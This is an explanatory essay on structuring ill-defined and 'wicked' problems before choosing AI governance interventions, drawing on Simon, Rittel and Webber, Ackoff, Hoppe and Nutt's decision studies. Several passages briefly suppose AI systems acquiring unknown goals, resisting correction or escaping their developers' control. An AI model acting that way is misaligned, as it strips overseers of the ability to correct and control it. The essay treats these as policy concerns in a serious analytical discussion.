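# Structuring Ill-Defined Problems Before Choosing AI Governance Interventions

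## What makes a problem ill-defined

A problem is ill-defined when the people facing it start without settled goals, limits or possible solutions, or disagree about them. Much of public policy begins this way. Suppose voters tell a legislature to "make AI safe", and the legislature asks three advisers what this means. A security adviser says the problem is misuse, because a terrorist group could use a capable model to plan a biological attack. A computer scientist says the problem is control, because developers cannot reliably tell what goals a system has picked up in training and may be unable to correct it later. A civil-rights lawyer says the problem is that employers and welfare offices already use automated systems to turn people away, and those people have no way to appeal.

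Each adviser has offered a problem definition, a statement of what is wrong, for whom, why it happens and what would count as improvement. Each definition leads to a different AI governance intervention, an action to change how people build or use AI. The security adviser wants a law requiring developers to test frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) for dangerous capabilities before release. The computer scientist wants a publicly funded research programme on inspecting and correcting such models. The lawyer wants a technical standard requiring every automated refusal to leave a record that a human reviewer can check. Even if the legislature carried out one of these competently, the other two advisers would still say that it had missed the problem.

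### Simon: structure as a matter of degree

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, wanted to know whether the computer programs of his day could cope with problems of this sort. The psychologist Walter Reitman had called them "ill-defined" in 1964; Simon preferred "ill structured", and many later writers use the two terms interchangeably. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, held that nobody could define a well-structured problem formally. He listed six marks instead, which a problem may have to a greater or lesser degree:

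1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between in a "problem space", a map of all the states that the search might reach or consider.
3. The solver can represent the permitted moves in that space, and also the moves that one might consider without being allowed to make them.
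4. Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Even chess, with its fixed rules and easily recognised checkmate, is only partly well structured. Simon called it well structured "in the small", over a single move, and ill structured "in the large", over a game. No player can search the whole game, so players choose the move that scores highest on some rough measure of a good position, and that move may still lose. They cannot take it back, and when the opponent replies unexpectedly, they have a new problem to define. Simon also held that structure depends partly on the solver's power. The success of chess programs, which now beat every human player, lends some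 support to this view, since the rules have stayed the same while far more search has become practical.

An architect who designs a house from scratch lacks even fixed rules and a clear result. At the outset, there is no test for a good house. The range of possible designs has no definite limit, and Simon's list of conceivable materials runs from reinforced concrete to ice and camel's hides. The client mentions a family size and a budget, but Simon remarks that the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly; nobody foresaw how New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

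In Simon's account, architects still finish houses by working through smaller problems, each of which reminds them of the next. An architect thinking about heating recalls an indoor temperature of 70 degrees, the coldest weather to expect and the heat that escapes through the walls, and then has a small, well-structured problem to solve. But the parts interact, so a choice that met every requirement when the architect made it may violate one of them by the end, and an architect who starts from the façade will arrive at a different house from one who starts from the floor plan. Organisations work in much the same way. In an account Simon quotes of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, some fourteen departments took part, each with a fairly clear task, and they met to bargain wherever their requirements conflicted.

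Simon concluded that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. Most problems start out ill structured and become well structured as someone prepares them for solving, and he saw no reason to think that this preparation requires a new kind of reasoning. His examples make this conclusion easier to reach than others might. The architect has one client, the Admiralty has a Board that approves the final design, and nobody in either example disputes the purpose of what is being designed.

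### Rittel and Webber's wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called the problems of social policy "wicked", meaning tricky or vicious, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of science and engineering. They listed ten properties of wicked problems.

Five of the ten properties concern formulation. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because what people need to know about it depends on the solution they have in mind. No one can list all its possible solutions or permissible steps. It is essentially unique, so a remedy from elsewhere may fail because of some local detail. It can always be regarded as a symptom of another problem, as street crime may be a symptom of poverty. Finally, people can explain it in several ways, and their choice of explanation determines the remedy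 they look for. The political scientist William Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, illustrates this last property with industrial pollution. Some people trace it to owners who pursue profit. Others trace it to managers who pursue promotion, and point out that socialist economies polluted just as badly. Still others trace it to consumers who want powerful cars and air travel. A regulator who accepts the consumer explanation has little reason to change corporate ownership.

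Three properties concern testing. Work on a wicked problem has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions can be judged good or bad but not true or false, and people with different interests will judge the same solution differently. There is also no immediate or ultimate test of a solution, because a policy's consequences keep spreading long after anyone has stopped measuring them.

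The other two concern reversibility. Every attempt is a "one-shot operation". A city, for example, cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then simply put the old neighbourhood back. The planner also has no right to be wrong. Scientists are not blamed for publishing hypotheses that others later refute, but planners are held responsible for what happens to the people affected by their decisions.

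A problem can have some of the ten properties of wicked problems without having the others. For example, the effects of a tax credit may be very hard to test, yet a legislature can repeal it the following year. Asking which of the ten properties a problem has is therefore more informative than asking whether it is wicked. Writers on AI governance disagree about which of them AI governance problems have.

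### Messes and the error of the third kind

Simon's architect copes by dividing the task into parts. Russell Ackoff, who helped found operations research as an academic subject in the United States, thought that this division often caused trouble. Ramage and Shipp (2020), in *Russell Ackoff*, trace the argument to a 1974 book in which he defined a "mess" as a system of interacting problems. On this view, no problem exists in isolation; an analyst produces "a problem" by abstracting it from a mess. Ackoff's main example was the city, where health, crime, schooling, transport and racial tension affect each other so strongly that treating each separately can make the whole worse. The three advisers' problems interact in a similar way. A law that keeps a model's inner workings secret to stop terrorists from copying it may also shut out the independent auditors the lawyer wants to let in.

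Simon knew of this danger. He thought a good procedure would divide a task into parts that are as self-contained as possible and settle the main interactions early. The disagreement is over how often a task can be divided this way. Ackoff was pessimistic about his own profession. In a 1972 address, he compared its meetings to wakes at which speakers recount "how messes were murdered by reducing them to problems". INFORMS (2009), the American society for operations research, recalled the address in its obituary of him.

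Someone who abstracts the wrong problem from a mess may still solve it correctly. Statisticians already had names for two kinds of error, the false alarm and the missed effect. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of its cases, an engineer brought a statistician nineteen particle diameters, explained that his method could not detect anything smaller than the last of them, and asked how to estimate the average size and the spread. The statistician was busy and handed him a paper on samples with one end cut off. The paper's technique was sound, but the diameters were not a sample. The engineer had let the particles settle in a liquid, and the timing of his readings fixed each diameter in advance; he had measured the share of particles larger than each one. He discovered that something was wrong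 only because one of his results fell far outside a table in the paper. Kimball blamed poor communication, and mostly the statistician, who he thought should have asked more questions.

Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error Kimball had named as the probability of having solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. They proposed to analyse it by representing a problem in several basic ways and comparing how its value changes between them. The definition is precise, but it assumes a set of rival representations and a common scale of value for comparing them, and parties to a policy dispute may not share either.

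Dunn retells a story of Ackoff's that shows how much depends on the choice of scale. Tenants of an office building complain about long waits for the lifts. Engineers propose more lifts, faster lifts or computerised control, but the building's rents cannot cover any of these. A junior member of staff then suggests putting mirrors in the lobbies, and the waits seem short because people look at themselves and each other. Dunn counts the mirrors as the right formulation and the engineers' proposals as errors of the third kind. That is fair if the problem was boredom. But an employer paying staff for the time they spent in the lobby might reasonably say that the engineers had the right problem and the mirrors were a cheap answer to a different one.

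### Agreement on values and certainty of knowledge

*Coping with intractable controversies* (Hisschemöller and Hoppe, 1995) sorts policy problems in a way that separates these sources of difficulty. A problem is a gap between how things are and how they ought to be (Hoppe, 2018, *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design*), so people can be unsure of the facts, divided over the values, or both. Combining these two dimensions gives four types of problem, and the table gives an example of each.

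| | Knowledge fairly certain | Knowledge uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Values largely agreed** | Structured: supplying clean drinking water | Moderately structured, with agreement on goals: preventing dementia |
| **Values disputed** | Moderately structured, with agreement on knowledge: legalising assisted dying | Unstructured: choosing a site for a hazardous-waste plant |

Engineers know how to purify water and hardly anyone objects to it, so officials can treat the water supply as routine. Nearly everyone wants fewer cases of dementia, but nobody can say with confidence which public programme would reduce them, so more research would help. Research would help much less with assisted dying, because doctors already know how to carry out the procedure and people disagree about whether the law should permit it. With a waste plant, residents may dispute both the risk estimates and the fairness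 of putting the risk on them, and each dispute makes the other worse.

The cells record how policymakers see a problem, and their view may be mistaken or may change. Following Rittel and Webber, Hoppe's *The social and political construction of public policy problems* lists house-building as a structured problem, but it refers the reader to Simon's architect for the contrary case. Both placements are defensible, because designing and building a house is routine for a builder with a standard plan but not for an architect without one. Hoppe also describes an accepted problem definition as fragile, since opponents can deny the facts, reject the values, or refuse the comparison that joins the two. He advises practitioners to treat every policy problem as unstructured at first and to spend up to a third or half of their analysis and design time on finding the right problem.

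### From optimisation to problem structuring

Operations research uses scientific and mostly mathematical methods to help organisations make decisions. It grew out of military planning in the Second World War and moved into industry, where its practitioners scheduled production, managed stocks and routed vehicles. In its classic form, the analyst writes down a set *X* of permitted options and a function *f* that scores each of them, then looks for the option *x* in *X* with the highest *f(x)*. The method needs somebody to supply *X* and *f*, but as practitioners took on work for town planners, health services and company boards in the 1960s and 1970s, they kept meeting clients who could supply neither. In a typical later case, a health authority in Manchester asked in 1997 for a more integrated children's service. A project team set out to write the "service specification" and found that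 the agencies did not agree on what a service specification was or which services it should cover.

According to INFORMS's *Taming Hard Problems with Soft O.R* (2009), most of the alternatives came out of engagements of this kind. John Friend and his colleagues developed the strategic choice approach in the 1960s while working with local authorities. Peter Checkland, who became a professor at Lancaster University in 1969, built soft systems methodology over a decade of industrial projects. He had started with engineering methods that made no allowance for conflicting human purposes. Colin Eden began to map how individual managers understood a shared situation. Criticism from inside the profession also encouraged the development of alternatives. The philosopher C. West Churchman had introduced it to Rittel's idea of wicked problems in a 1967 editorial, and Ackoff's *The Future of Operational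 Research is Past* (1979) attacked its reliance on optimisation and its claim to objectivity. In the 1980s writers began to group the new procedures as "problem structuring methods".

In all of these methods, a group builds a shared model, usually of words and diagrams, to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it. A facilitator runs the workshop and helps build the model, but the members supply its content because they know the situation and will have to act on the result. The model must be plain enough for everyone to follow and challenge. It keeps differing views and objectives visible, where a conventional analyst would combine them into a single score, and it leaves room for uncertainty and missing data. INFORMS describes the aim as exploration, learning and commitment, and success is measured by whether the parties agree on what to do.

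This test is weaker than requiring an optimum, and a group can pass it while still committing an error of the third kind. The methods gained wide acceptance among practitioners in Britain but almost none in the United States, where the leading journals kept publishing mathematical papers and university courses followed the journals. Even supporters have rarely examined how well the methods fit the problems. In *The Construction of Wicked Problems*, Yearworth and White (2021) observe that operations researchers tend to assume these methods suit wicked problems. Using citation analysis, they found other traditions with their own methods for the same kind of problem, and suggested that operations researchers reconsider how far theirs apply.

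## Whether AI governance is an ill-defined problem

Problem structuring methods can help AI governance only where its problems are ill-defined. Writers on the subject disagree about how often that is, partly because they have different decisions in mind. For example, stopping thieves from copying a model is a fairly clear task, but deciding how far society should come to depend on such models is not.

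### The case for "super wicked" problems

Gruetzemacher (2018) gave an early and sweeping answer in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*. He accepted Rittel and Webber's claim that scientific methods cannot settle social policy problems, and applied a more severe category to AI strategy and policy, the "super wicked" problem, which Levin, Cashore and colleagues devised in 2007 to describe climate change. Super wicked problems have four features. Time is running out, so the problem gets harder the longer policymakers take. No central authority controls it. The people trying to solve it also help to cause it. Decision-makers discount the future, choosing short-term benefits despite strong evidence of later harm.

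Gruetzemacher then divided AI policy into three classes. At the top he put a single problem, the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system of general ability that can repeatedly improve itself. Below it he put the problems of narrower AI, with mass job automation and military AI as his examples. At the bottom he put "ancillary" problems such as algorithmic accountability and the automation of healthcare. He considered these wicked but not super wicked, and set them aside because he expected them to make only a marginal difference to humanity's future. He checked the other problems against the four marks, with these results:

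| Mark | Safe AGI | Job automation | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | Most surveyed experts expected AGI within 100 years | One estimate put 47% of US jobs at high risk over two decades | The US military already used autonomous drones |
| No central authority | No intergovernmental body worked on it, and private groups coordinated poorly | No intergovernmental body dealt with it | No body dealt with it, though states had begun talks at the UN |
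| Those seeking to end the problem also cause it | Part of what people spend on AI pays for more development | A country that regulates automation hurts its own economy | States want mature weapons before they accept limits |
| People discount the future | People will not give up better lives now for later safety | Consumers and politicians act on short-term gains | Policymakers put strategic advantage first |

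His last premise was that these problems are entangled. Military research might produce tiny drones that spy on and disrupt AI projects. Mass unemployment might lead voters to elect populists, who might then abandon agreements on AI safety. Nobody can say which future would be best for all of humanity, and he considered this arguably another super wicked problem entangled with the rest. He concluded that AGI policy is harder than any recognised super wicked problem, including climate change.

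Some of the table's entries are now less accurate than others. Many forecasters now expect AGI within years, so the deadline looks much closer than it did in 2018. Governments have founded AI safety institutes and held summits, but no world body can order a developer to stop.

A larger difficulty is that the four marks describe obstacles to action, and a problem can have all of them and still be well defined. Suppose two countries share a leaking dam. They have little time and no common authority, and they caused the leak by putting off repairs to save money. They may still agree completely on what is wrong and how to fix it. Entanglement bears more directly on definition, because it is what Ackoff meant by a mess. An analyst who studies unemployment alone, for example, may miss its effect on safety agreements. But Gruetzemacher supports the links between his problems mainly with scenarios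 of what could happen. His ranking also depends on a boundary judgement, a decision about which people, harms and facts count as part of the problem. He ranks accountability as ancillary, but a lawyer whose clients have lost their benefits because of an automated system would disagree.

Gruetzemacher also disagreed with Carrick Flynn, who had written in 2017 that AI strategy needed "disentanglement research" before most people could usefully work on it. Flynn advised newcomers to build skills and wait for clearer questions. Gruetzemacher feared that this would shut people out while others set policies that would be hard to change. He proposed an online platform where anyone could help map the arguments, which resembles problem structuring, but he did not report testing it.

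### Whether precision removes the difficulty

Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. They reviewed research on ten problems chosen by AI2050, a funding programme set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and judged that realistic and sufficiently precise versions of these problems are not wicked. They also saw a temptation to call the problems wicked and move on to something else.

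Leech and colleagues begin by separating facts from values. If a problem is mostly about facts, and people agree on a loss function (a rule that combines several measures of an outcome into one score to minimise), then a near-optimal solution should exist. City plumbing is a problem of this kind, but a mass-transit system is not, because it has many competing effects. They put two of the ten problems in the same category as plumbing: overcoming the technical limits of current AI, and using AI to make major contributions in science and elsewhere. Researchers agree on how to tell whether they have succeeded at either. For example, the review listed the inability to carry out long plans as a limit of AI at the time. Models in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and people could recognise this improvement without first settling a question of values.

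Five of the ten problems invoke values directly: aligning AI with human goals, including everyone in its benefits, deploying it responsibly, handling its geopolitical effects and governing it well. The review concedes that these are better candidates for being wicked problems. Work on them has no natural end, and no test can show that a solution is correct. For example, a democrat would count a technology that helped informed voters control their government as progress in governance, while a supporter of rule by surveillance would want quite different breakthroughs.

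The argument depends heavily on people agreeing on a loss function. When they disagree, making the problem precise also means choosing a side. For example, a legislature could replace "make AI safe" with "make sure that models refuse 99% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens". Engineers could then test whether models met this target, but an adviser worried about developers losing control of their systems would say that the legislature had solved a different problem.

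Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means. They trace the difficulty to vagueness. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, at some point it stops being a heap, but nobody can say which grain made the difference. Philosophers explain this in three ways, and Dobbe and colleagues match each explanation with an approach to AI:

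- An exact boundary exists, but people do not know where it is. Researchers who want machines to learn human preferences by observing human choices make a similar assumption about values. Their approach runs into trouble where behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it means surveillance.
- The world contains no such boundary, and no single scheme can represent everything people value. Critics who hold this view tend to reject some systems outright, facial recognition among them, which leaves open what anyone should build instead.
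- The boundary lies wherever a community agrees to put it. Computer scientists who write formal definitions of fairness work in this spirit, but "fairness" means different things inside and outside their field.

Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For example, one design for a system that assesses welfare claims might wrongly refuse fewer people, while another gives everyone it refuses a reason that they can understand and contest. Neither design is plainly better, but they are not equal either, because a slight improvement to one would not settle the choice. Chang had a single decision-maker in mind. When claimants, officials and taxpayers all have a stake, they may also disagree about how to formulate the problem, and they have unequal power to get their way. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that developers should not choose on other people's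 behalf, but should open channels through which those affected can help set the criteria, and should treat dissent as a sign that the specification needs to change. Their framework is conceptual, and they give no evidence that such channels produce agreement.

Their argument does little to weaken Leech and colleagues' claim about technical limits, but it does weaken the hope that precision will make problems involving values solvable. The two groups of problems are also less distinct than the review implies. Newman and Head's *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* examined three cases in which scientific knowledge was central, and questioned the usual assumption that technical problems yield to step-by-step methods while social ones are wicked. Climate sensitivity, a measure of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide rises, illustrates their point. Modellers' choices about how to represent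 this seemingly physical quantity affect later results that governments use to make moral and political decisions.

### Solving problems and finding them

Both sides of this dispute start from a list of problems. Liu and Maas (2021), in *‘Solving for X?’*, ask where such lists come from. They observe that most strategies for AI governance address clear, separate clusters of problems that somebody has defined in advance. They call this problem-solving, and consider it necessary but insufficient. They want researchers to do "problem-finding" as well, which means looking for difficulties that nobody has yet put on the list. Their framework has four levels, two for each kind of work. Simple illustrations might be:

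- **Level 0, "business-as-usual" (problem-solving).** A court applies ordinary product-liability law to a faulty diagnostic system, as it would to a faulty X-ray machine.
- **Level 1, "governance puzzle-solving" (problem-solving).** Legislators find a gap in the law, such as who is liable when a car with no driver hits a pedestrian, and write a rule to fill it.
- **Level 2, "governance disruptor-finding" (problem-finding).** A regulator that consults the public on new rules asks whether the replies still show what people think once AI can write a million of them overnight.
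- **Level 3, "charting macrostrategic trajectories" (problem-finding).** Researchers ask where a long series of reasonable decisions might lead, for example whether a society that hands one task after another to AI could still take them back.

A problem may be well defined at one level and not at another. For example, legislators can write a clear rule about driverless cars without asking whether the country should depend on them. But nobody can know when the search for problems is complete, and a regulator that has to publish a rule by the spring cannot keep looking forever. Liu and Maas sensibly treat problem-finding and problem-solving as complementary, but this leaves open how much time an organisation should give to each.

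### Objections to the word "wicked"

Several scholars think the concept of a wicked problem does more harm than good. The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, complain that Rittel and Webber's list of properties is so vague that on a broad reading every social problem is wicked, and on a narrow reading almost none is. They call the word a dramatic label that doesn't help researchers or policymakers decide what to do. They also think the concept rests on an outdated pessimism about social science. Rittel and Webber wrote that the search for scientific bases for social policy was bound to fail, but the economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee have since won a Nobel prize for using field experiments to test ways to relieve poverty.

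This last point applies better to some AI policies than to others. A government could try a retraining scheme in fifty towns and compare them with fifty others. It could not test a worldwide pause in AI development this way, because no country would be left out of the pause for comparison.

Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept of wickedness. They replace it with "problematicity", the distance between the people who are inquiring into a problem. This distance is mainly political, and covers interests and institutions as well as ideas. A problem becomes highly problematic only when people stay too far apart to reach even partial answers. Practitioners cope by breaking the problem into smaller questions, closing some and opening others, until they have enough partial answers to act on. In a later paper, *The politicality of problem structuring*, Hoppe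 and Turnbull warn that people in power tend to present a problem as more settled than it is. If a company announced that safety simply means passing a certain set of tests, its critics would have to reopen the question of what safety means before they could dispute the company's answer.

Others keep the concept of wicked problems but treat wickedness as a matter of degree. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, propose a typology that matches kinds of collaboration to kinds of problem. They consider it unrealistic, and perhaps unnecessary, to demand that the hardest problems be solved, and say policymakers should aim to make progress on them or manage them better. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) explains in its summary of the paper that people who think all wicked problems are equally wicked use one approach for all of them, which is unlikely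 to suit any particular one.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, partly answers the complaint that the label has no consequences for action. Her subject is the use of AI on environmental problems, but her way of sorting problems would also apply to AI governance. Turning a wind farm's turbines to produce the most energy is a tame problem, and standard methods suit it. Where values are contested, she asks developers to map the wider system and show the trade-offs between objectives. Where knowledge is lacking, she asks for foresight and for solutions that hold up under many possible futures. Fully wicked problems need all of this, plus continued monitoring and a way to revise the system. The label does guide action in her scheme, but only because she divides it by its causes. Those causes, contested values and missing knowledge, are almost the same two dimensions that Hisschemöller and Hoppe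 used in 1995 without the word "wicked".

### Four decisions compared

An analyst can ask how certain the knowledge is and how much people agree on values for one decision at a time. The answers differ widely across four decisions that governments and AI developers face.

The clearest of the four is how to secure a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security staff are uncertain how skilled their attackers will be, whether an employee might leak the files and whether their defences would hold against a foreign intelligence service. They can reduce some of this uncertainty by hiring people to attempt a break-in, but they cannot distinguish an undetected theft from no theft. If the developer has already decided to keep the weights secret, the problem is close to structured, because people mostly agree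 on the aim and disagree only about how much inconvenience and expense to accept. Better security would not settle the earlier question of whether developers should keep weights secret at all. Supporters of open release want outsiders to be able to study and adapt powerful models, and opponents fear that terrorists would do the same.

Setting a test for dangerous biological capability involves far more uncertainty. The test should show whether a model would enable someone to make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. A high score in a written examination may not show this, since laboratory work also takes practical skill. A model may also do better after release, when users find new ways of prompting it. Researchers can learn something by giving novices a harmless laboratory task, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine, but nobody can ethically run the conclusive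 experiment. People widely agree on the goal, so this is mostly the kind of problem that more research would help with, and a precise version of it fits Leech and colleagues' argument fairly well. But someone still has to choose a pass mark. A stricter one will let through fewer dangerous models but block legitimate vaccine researchers more often, and experiments cannot determine how many delayed vaccines are worth one prevented attack.

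The balance between uncertainty and dispute is different for job losses. Economists are uncertain how many jobs will go, how quickly, and what new work will replace them. The 47% in Gruetzemacher's table estimates the share of jobs that computers might technically be able to do, and is not a forecast of unemployment. Even if economists knew for certain that 40,000 call-centre workers would lose their jobs next year, people would still disagree about what the workers had lost and whether the cost should fall on them, their employers, the companies that built the AI or taxpayers. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* warns that work can change faster than people can "retrain, bargain or move", and each of these verbs suggests a different remedy: training, stronger unions or help with housing. Gruetzemacher settles part of the dispute without discussion. He writes that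 regulation would only hurt national economies and that the problem can realistically only be managed, which rules out slowing automation before the workers have been consulted. This is an unstructured problem, and a better forecast would resolve only part of it.

Deciding whether to pause AI development involves deep uncertainty and disagreement. Nobody knows how close developers are to building a system they could not control, whether safety researchers would make good use of the extra time, or whether every country would comply. People disagree about which risks are worth taking and who has the right to decide for everyone else. Two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, yet one may want to stop at once while the other, whose child has an incurable disease, wants to go on. There is also no agreement on what a pause would cover. It might apply only to training models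 above a certain size, to releasing new models, or to all research that makes AI more capable.

Still, facts could change more minds here than in the dispute over job losses. Some people oppose a pause mainly because they expect rivals to cheat, and some support one mainly because they expect disaster soon. Turnbull and Hoppe's advice to look for smaller questions is therefore somewhat useful here. For instance, supporters and opponents of a pause could jointly commission a study of whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, and agree beforehand on what would count as detection.

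## What happens when a solution is fixed too early

Legislatures and companies often choose an intervention while people still disagree about the problem. Premature commitment means settling on a solution before examining the objectives and the alternatives. It may do little damage if the choice is easy to reverse, as when a minister can drop a policy the day after picking it. It becomes dangerous when lock-in follows, a state in which an earlier choice has become hard to reverse even if people know of a better one. Careful choices can also end in lock-in. A city may compare every possible route for its metro and still be unable to move the tunnels when its population shifts.

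### How a hasty choice becomes hard to reverse

Suppose the legislature that wanted to "make AI safe" accepts the security adviser's definition within a week and requires developers to test frontier models for their ability to help with biological weapons. A new agency spends €40 million on laboratories. The minister tells voters that the tests have made AI safe. Universities start to train examiners, and insurers write the test certificate into their contracts. Three years later, several testing companies earn most of their income from the required tests and have hired lobbyists to defend the law. The legislature then learns that the most serious harm comes from systems escaping their developers' control, which the tests do not measure. It can still rewrite the law, but it would have to write off the laboratories, embarrass the minister, retrain the examiners and fight the companies.

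People are more inclined to continue with something once they have put money, time or effort into it, even though what they have spent should not affect the decision, because they cannot get it back. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) explains this "sunk-cost effect" by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Abandoning a project makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of success. Reputation adds to the effect. People who have defended a project in public keep defending it against new evidence because they would otherwise have to admit a mistake.

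Institutions and interests lock in a solution more slowly. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, draw on historians of American health insurance to show how. In the 1930s the United States exempted prepaid hospital plans, such as the one that became Blue Cross, from tax. Members liked the benefit, so removing it would have been unpopular from the start. Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to run the private system, and colleges trained accountants and other staff whose jobs then depended on it. Workers without insurance saw what their neighbours had and asked for the same. Blue Cross had 600,000 members in 1937, about 6 million in 1940 and more than 15 million in 1945, and as membership grew, a public system became harder to introduce. A minor tax rule was enough to start this process, although nobody had decided on private insurance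 for the whole country.

### Nutt's study of 356 decisions

The best-known evidence on committing to a solution too early comes from Paul Nutt, a management scientist at Ohio State University who spent two decades collecting decisions made by organisations in the United States and Canada. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) covers 356 of these decisions, about a quarter of them from public agencies. They range from buying a hospital scanner to restructuring the US Veterans Administration.

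For each case, a top executive suggested a current decision and supplied documents about it. Nutt interviewed the person who had made the decision and, separately, one of two colleagues responsible for carrying it out. He wrote a summary of the steps they had taken and revised it until both agreed. He kept a case only if the accounts matched and contained enough detail. He then sorted the summaries into piles according to the tactics the managers had used, and a colleague who repeated the sorting agreed with him 90% of the time.

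Nutt measured success mainly by whether the organisation used what it had decided on. A merger counted as a success if the companies completed it, and a new information system counted as a failure if staff kept using the old one. He checked again two years after the decision first took effect. The table shows how managers set a direction at the start and how often the resulting decision was still in full use at that point.

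| How managers set a direction | Decisions | Share of all decisions | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a ready-made idea | 131 | 37% | 42% |
| Analysed a problem to find a remedy | 92 | 26% | 44% |
| Stated an objective and left the means open | 107 | 30% | 58% |
| Demonstrated a need by comparing performance with a new norm | 26 | 7% | 92% |

One ready-made idea was a solar heat pump. During an energy crisis, a firm offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell the pump if the manufacturer would develop the pump's heat wheel. The manufacturer searched for eight years without finding a durable material that held moisture. Its chief executive did not consider a pump without a heat wheel, or any other way to heat and cool houses efficiently. He or she gave up only when energy became cheaper. Nobody in the company had checked whether the pump would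 increase sales. By contrast, a hospital chief executive under pressure from an insurer set a target for cutting costs and let the departments work out how to meet it, and the insurer accepted the result.

Problem analysis, at 44%, did about as badly as starting from a ready-made idea, which suggests that studying a problem first is not enough. Nutt's example is an Ohio agency with a growing backlog of social security appeals. The director and his staff analysed the backlog and decided to process similar claims together, without asking why there were more claims. By the time the director stumbled on the reason, a loophole that had accidentally loosened the eligibility rules, claims were taking a year to process. The agency had analysed the problem and still committed an error of the third kind. Nutt thinks such analyses fail because managers define the problem in haste and then look for solutions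 only within that definition. Listing problems also makes staff defensive, since they may get the blame.

Nutt's results are also limited by his measure of success, which is whether the organisation kept using what it decided on. A pricing policy that drove customers away for two years would count as a success if the company kept it. Abandoning an information system would count as a failure, even if it was the right choice. Lock-in would make decisions look more successful, because an organisation that cannot get out of a bad decision keeps using it. Nutt reports that the decisions with more use also had higher value, but the value ratings came from the colleagues responsible for carrying out the decisions, so they are weak evidence that the decisions did good.

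Another difficulty is that Nutt's sample probably contains too few ill-defined problems. Executives picked the decisions, and most of them offered one of their own. Nutt also excluded cases in which people could not agree about what had happened, and those may well be the cases in which they had disagreed about the problem.

The tactics were not assigned at random, so the circumstances that led a manager to use one may also explain how the decision turned out. To demonstrate a need, a manager has to find comparable organisations that perform better. One company's chairperson, for example, showed that boards elsewhere were much less involved in daily operations. When such a comparison is available, the problem is already fairly clear, and the decision might have succeeded whatever the manager did. A manager whose colleagues are certain to resist may impose a ready-made idea because no agreement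 is possible, and the resistance may then defeat it. The 92% is also only 24 of 26 decisions. The managers who made them spent a lot of time talking to the people whose support they needed, so they may have succeeded because they were better at persuading people rather than because they understood the problem better.

The study does provide good evidence that organisations commonly settle on a solution early, and that many of those solutions fall out of use. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than a fifth of the decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest. Nutt also disputes that haste saves time. He writes that managers who justified the need to act, and did not impose a solution, cut the length of the process "by 300 percent". That is impossible as stated, though he may have meant that the other managers took several times as long.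 Ohio State University's *Effective Decision-Making Tactics* (1998), a press release about his closely related study of 376 decisions, makes the more cautious claim that the best tactics take time, but quick fixes fail more often and leave managers to clean up afterwards.

### Two Dutch railways

Large public projects are better documented than most company decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues used the records of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry to look for lock-in on two railway projects. The Betuweroute, which opened in 2007, carries freight about 160 kilometres from the port of Rotterdam towards Germany. HSL-South is the Dutch part of a high-speed line connecting Amsterdam with Brussels and Paris.

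In both projects the government started from the solution. A 1990 national transport plan included the Betuweroute as the answer to a shortage of rail capacity, and the chairman of a later commission on the line concluded that it had reached the agenda before anyone had studied the alternatives. Officials described the problem as how to develop Rotterdam's harbour, but they considered hardly anything except railways and never fully examined whether barges could carry more of the freight. The government had also agreed with Germany to connect the line to the German network. When critics questioned whether the country needed the railway, the cabinet commissioned more research and started the planning procedure at the same time. The national economic planning bureau later found more capacity on the route than expected, which would have allowed the government to build the line in phases, but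 decision-makers did not consider this.

Parliament formally decided to build both railways in 1996. Cantarelli and colleagues put the "real" decision in 1992, when the planning procedure began and withdrawal stopped being a practical option. The date makes a large difference to the apparent overrun:

| | Final cost | Overrun against the 1996 estimate | Overrun against the 1992 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
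| Betuweroute | €4.66 billion | 12.7% | 64.6% |
| HSL-South | €7.17 billion | 110% | 404% |

These percentages imply that the Betuweroute's estimated cost rose by nearly half, from about €2.8 billion when the cabinet committed itself to the railway to about €4.1 billion when Parliament formally approved it.

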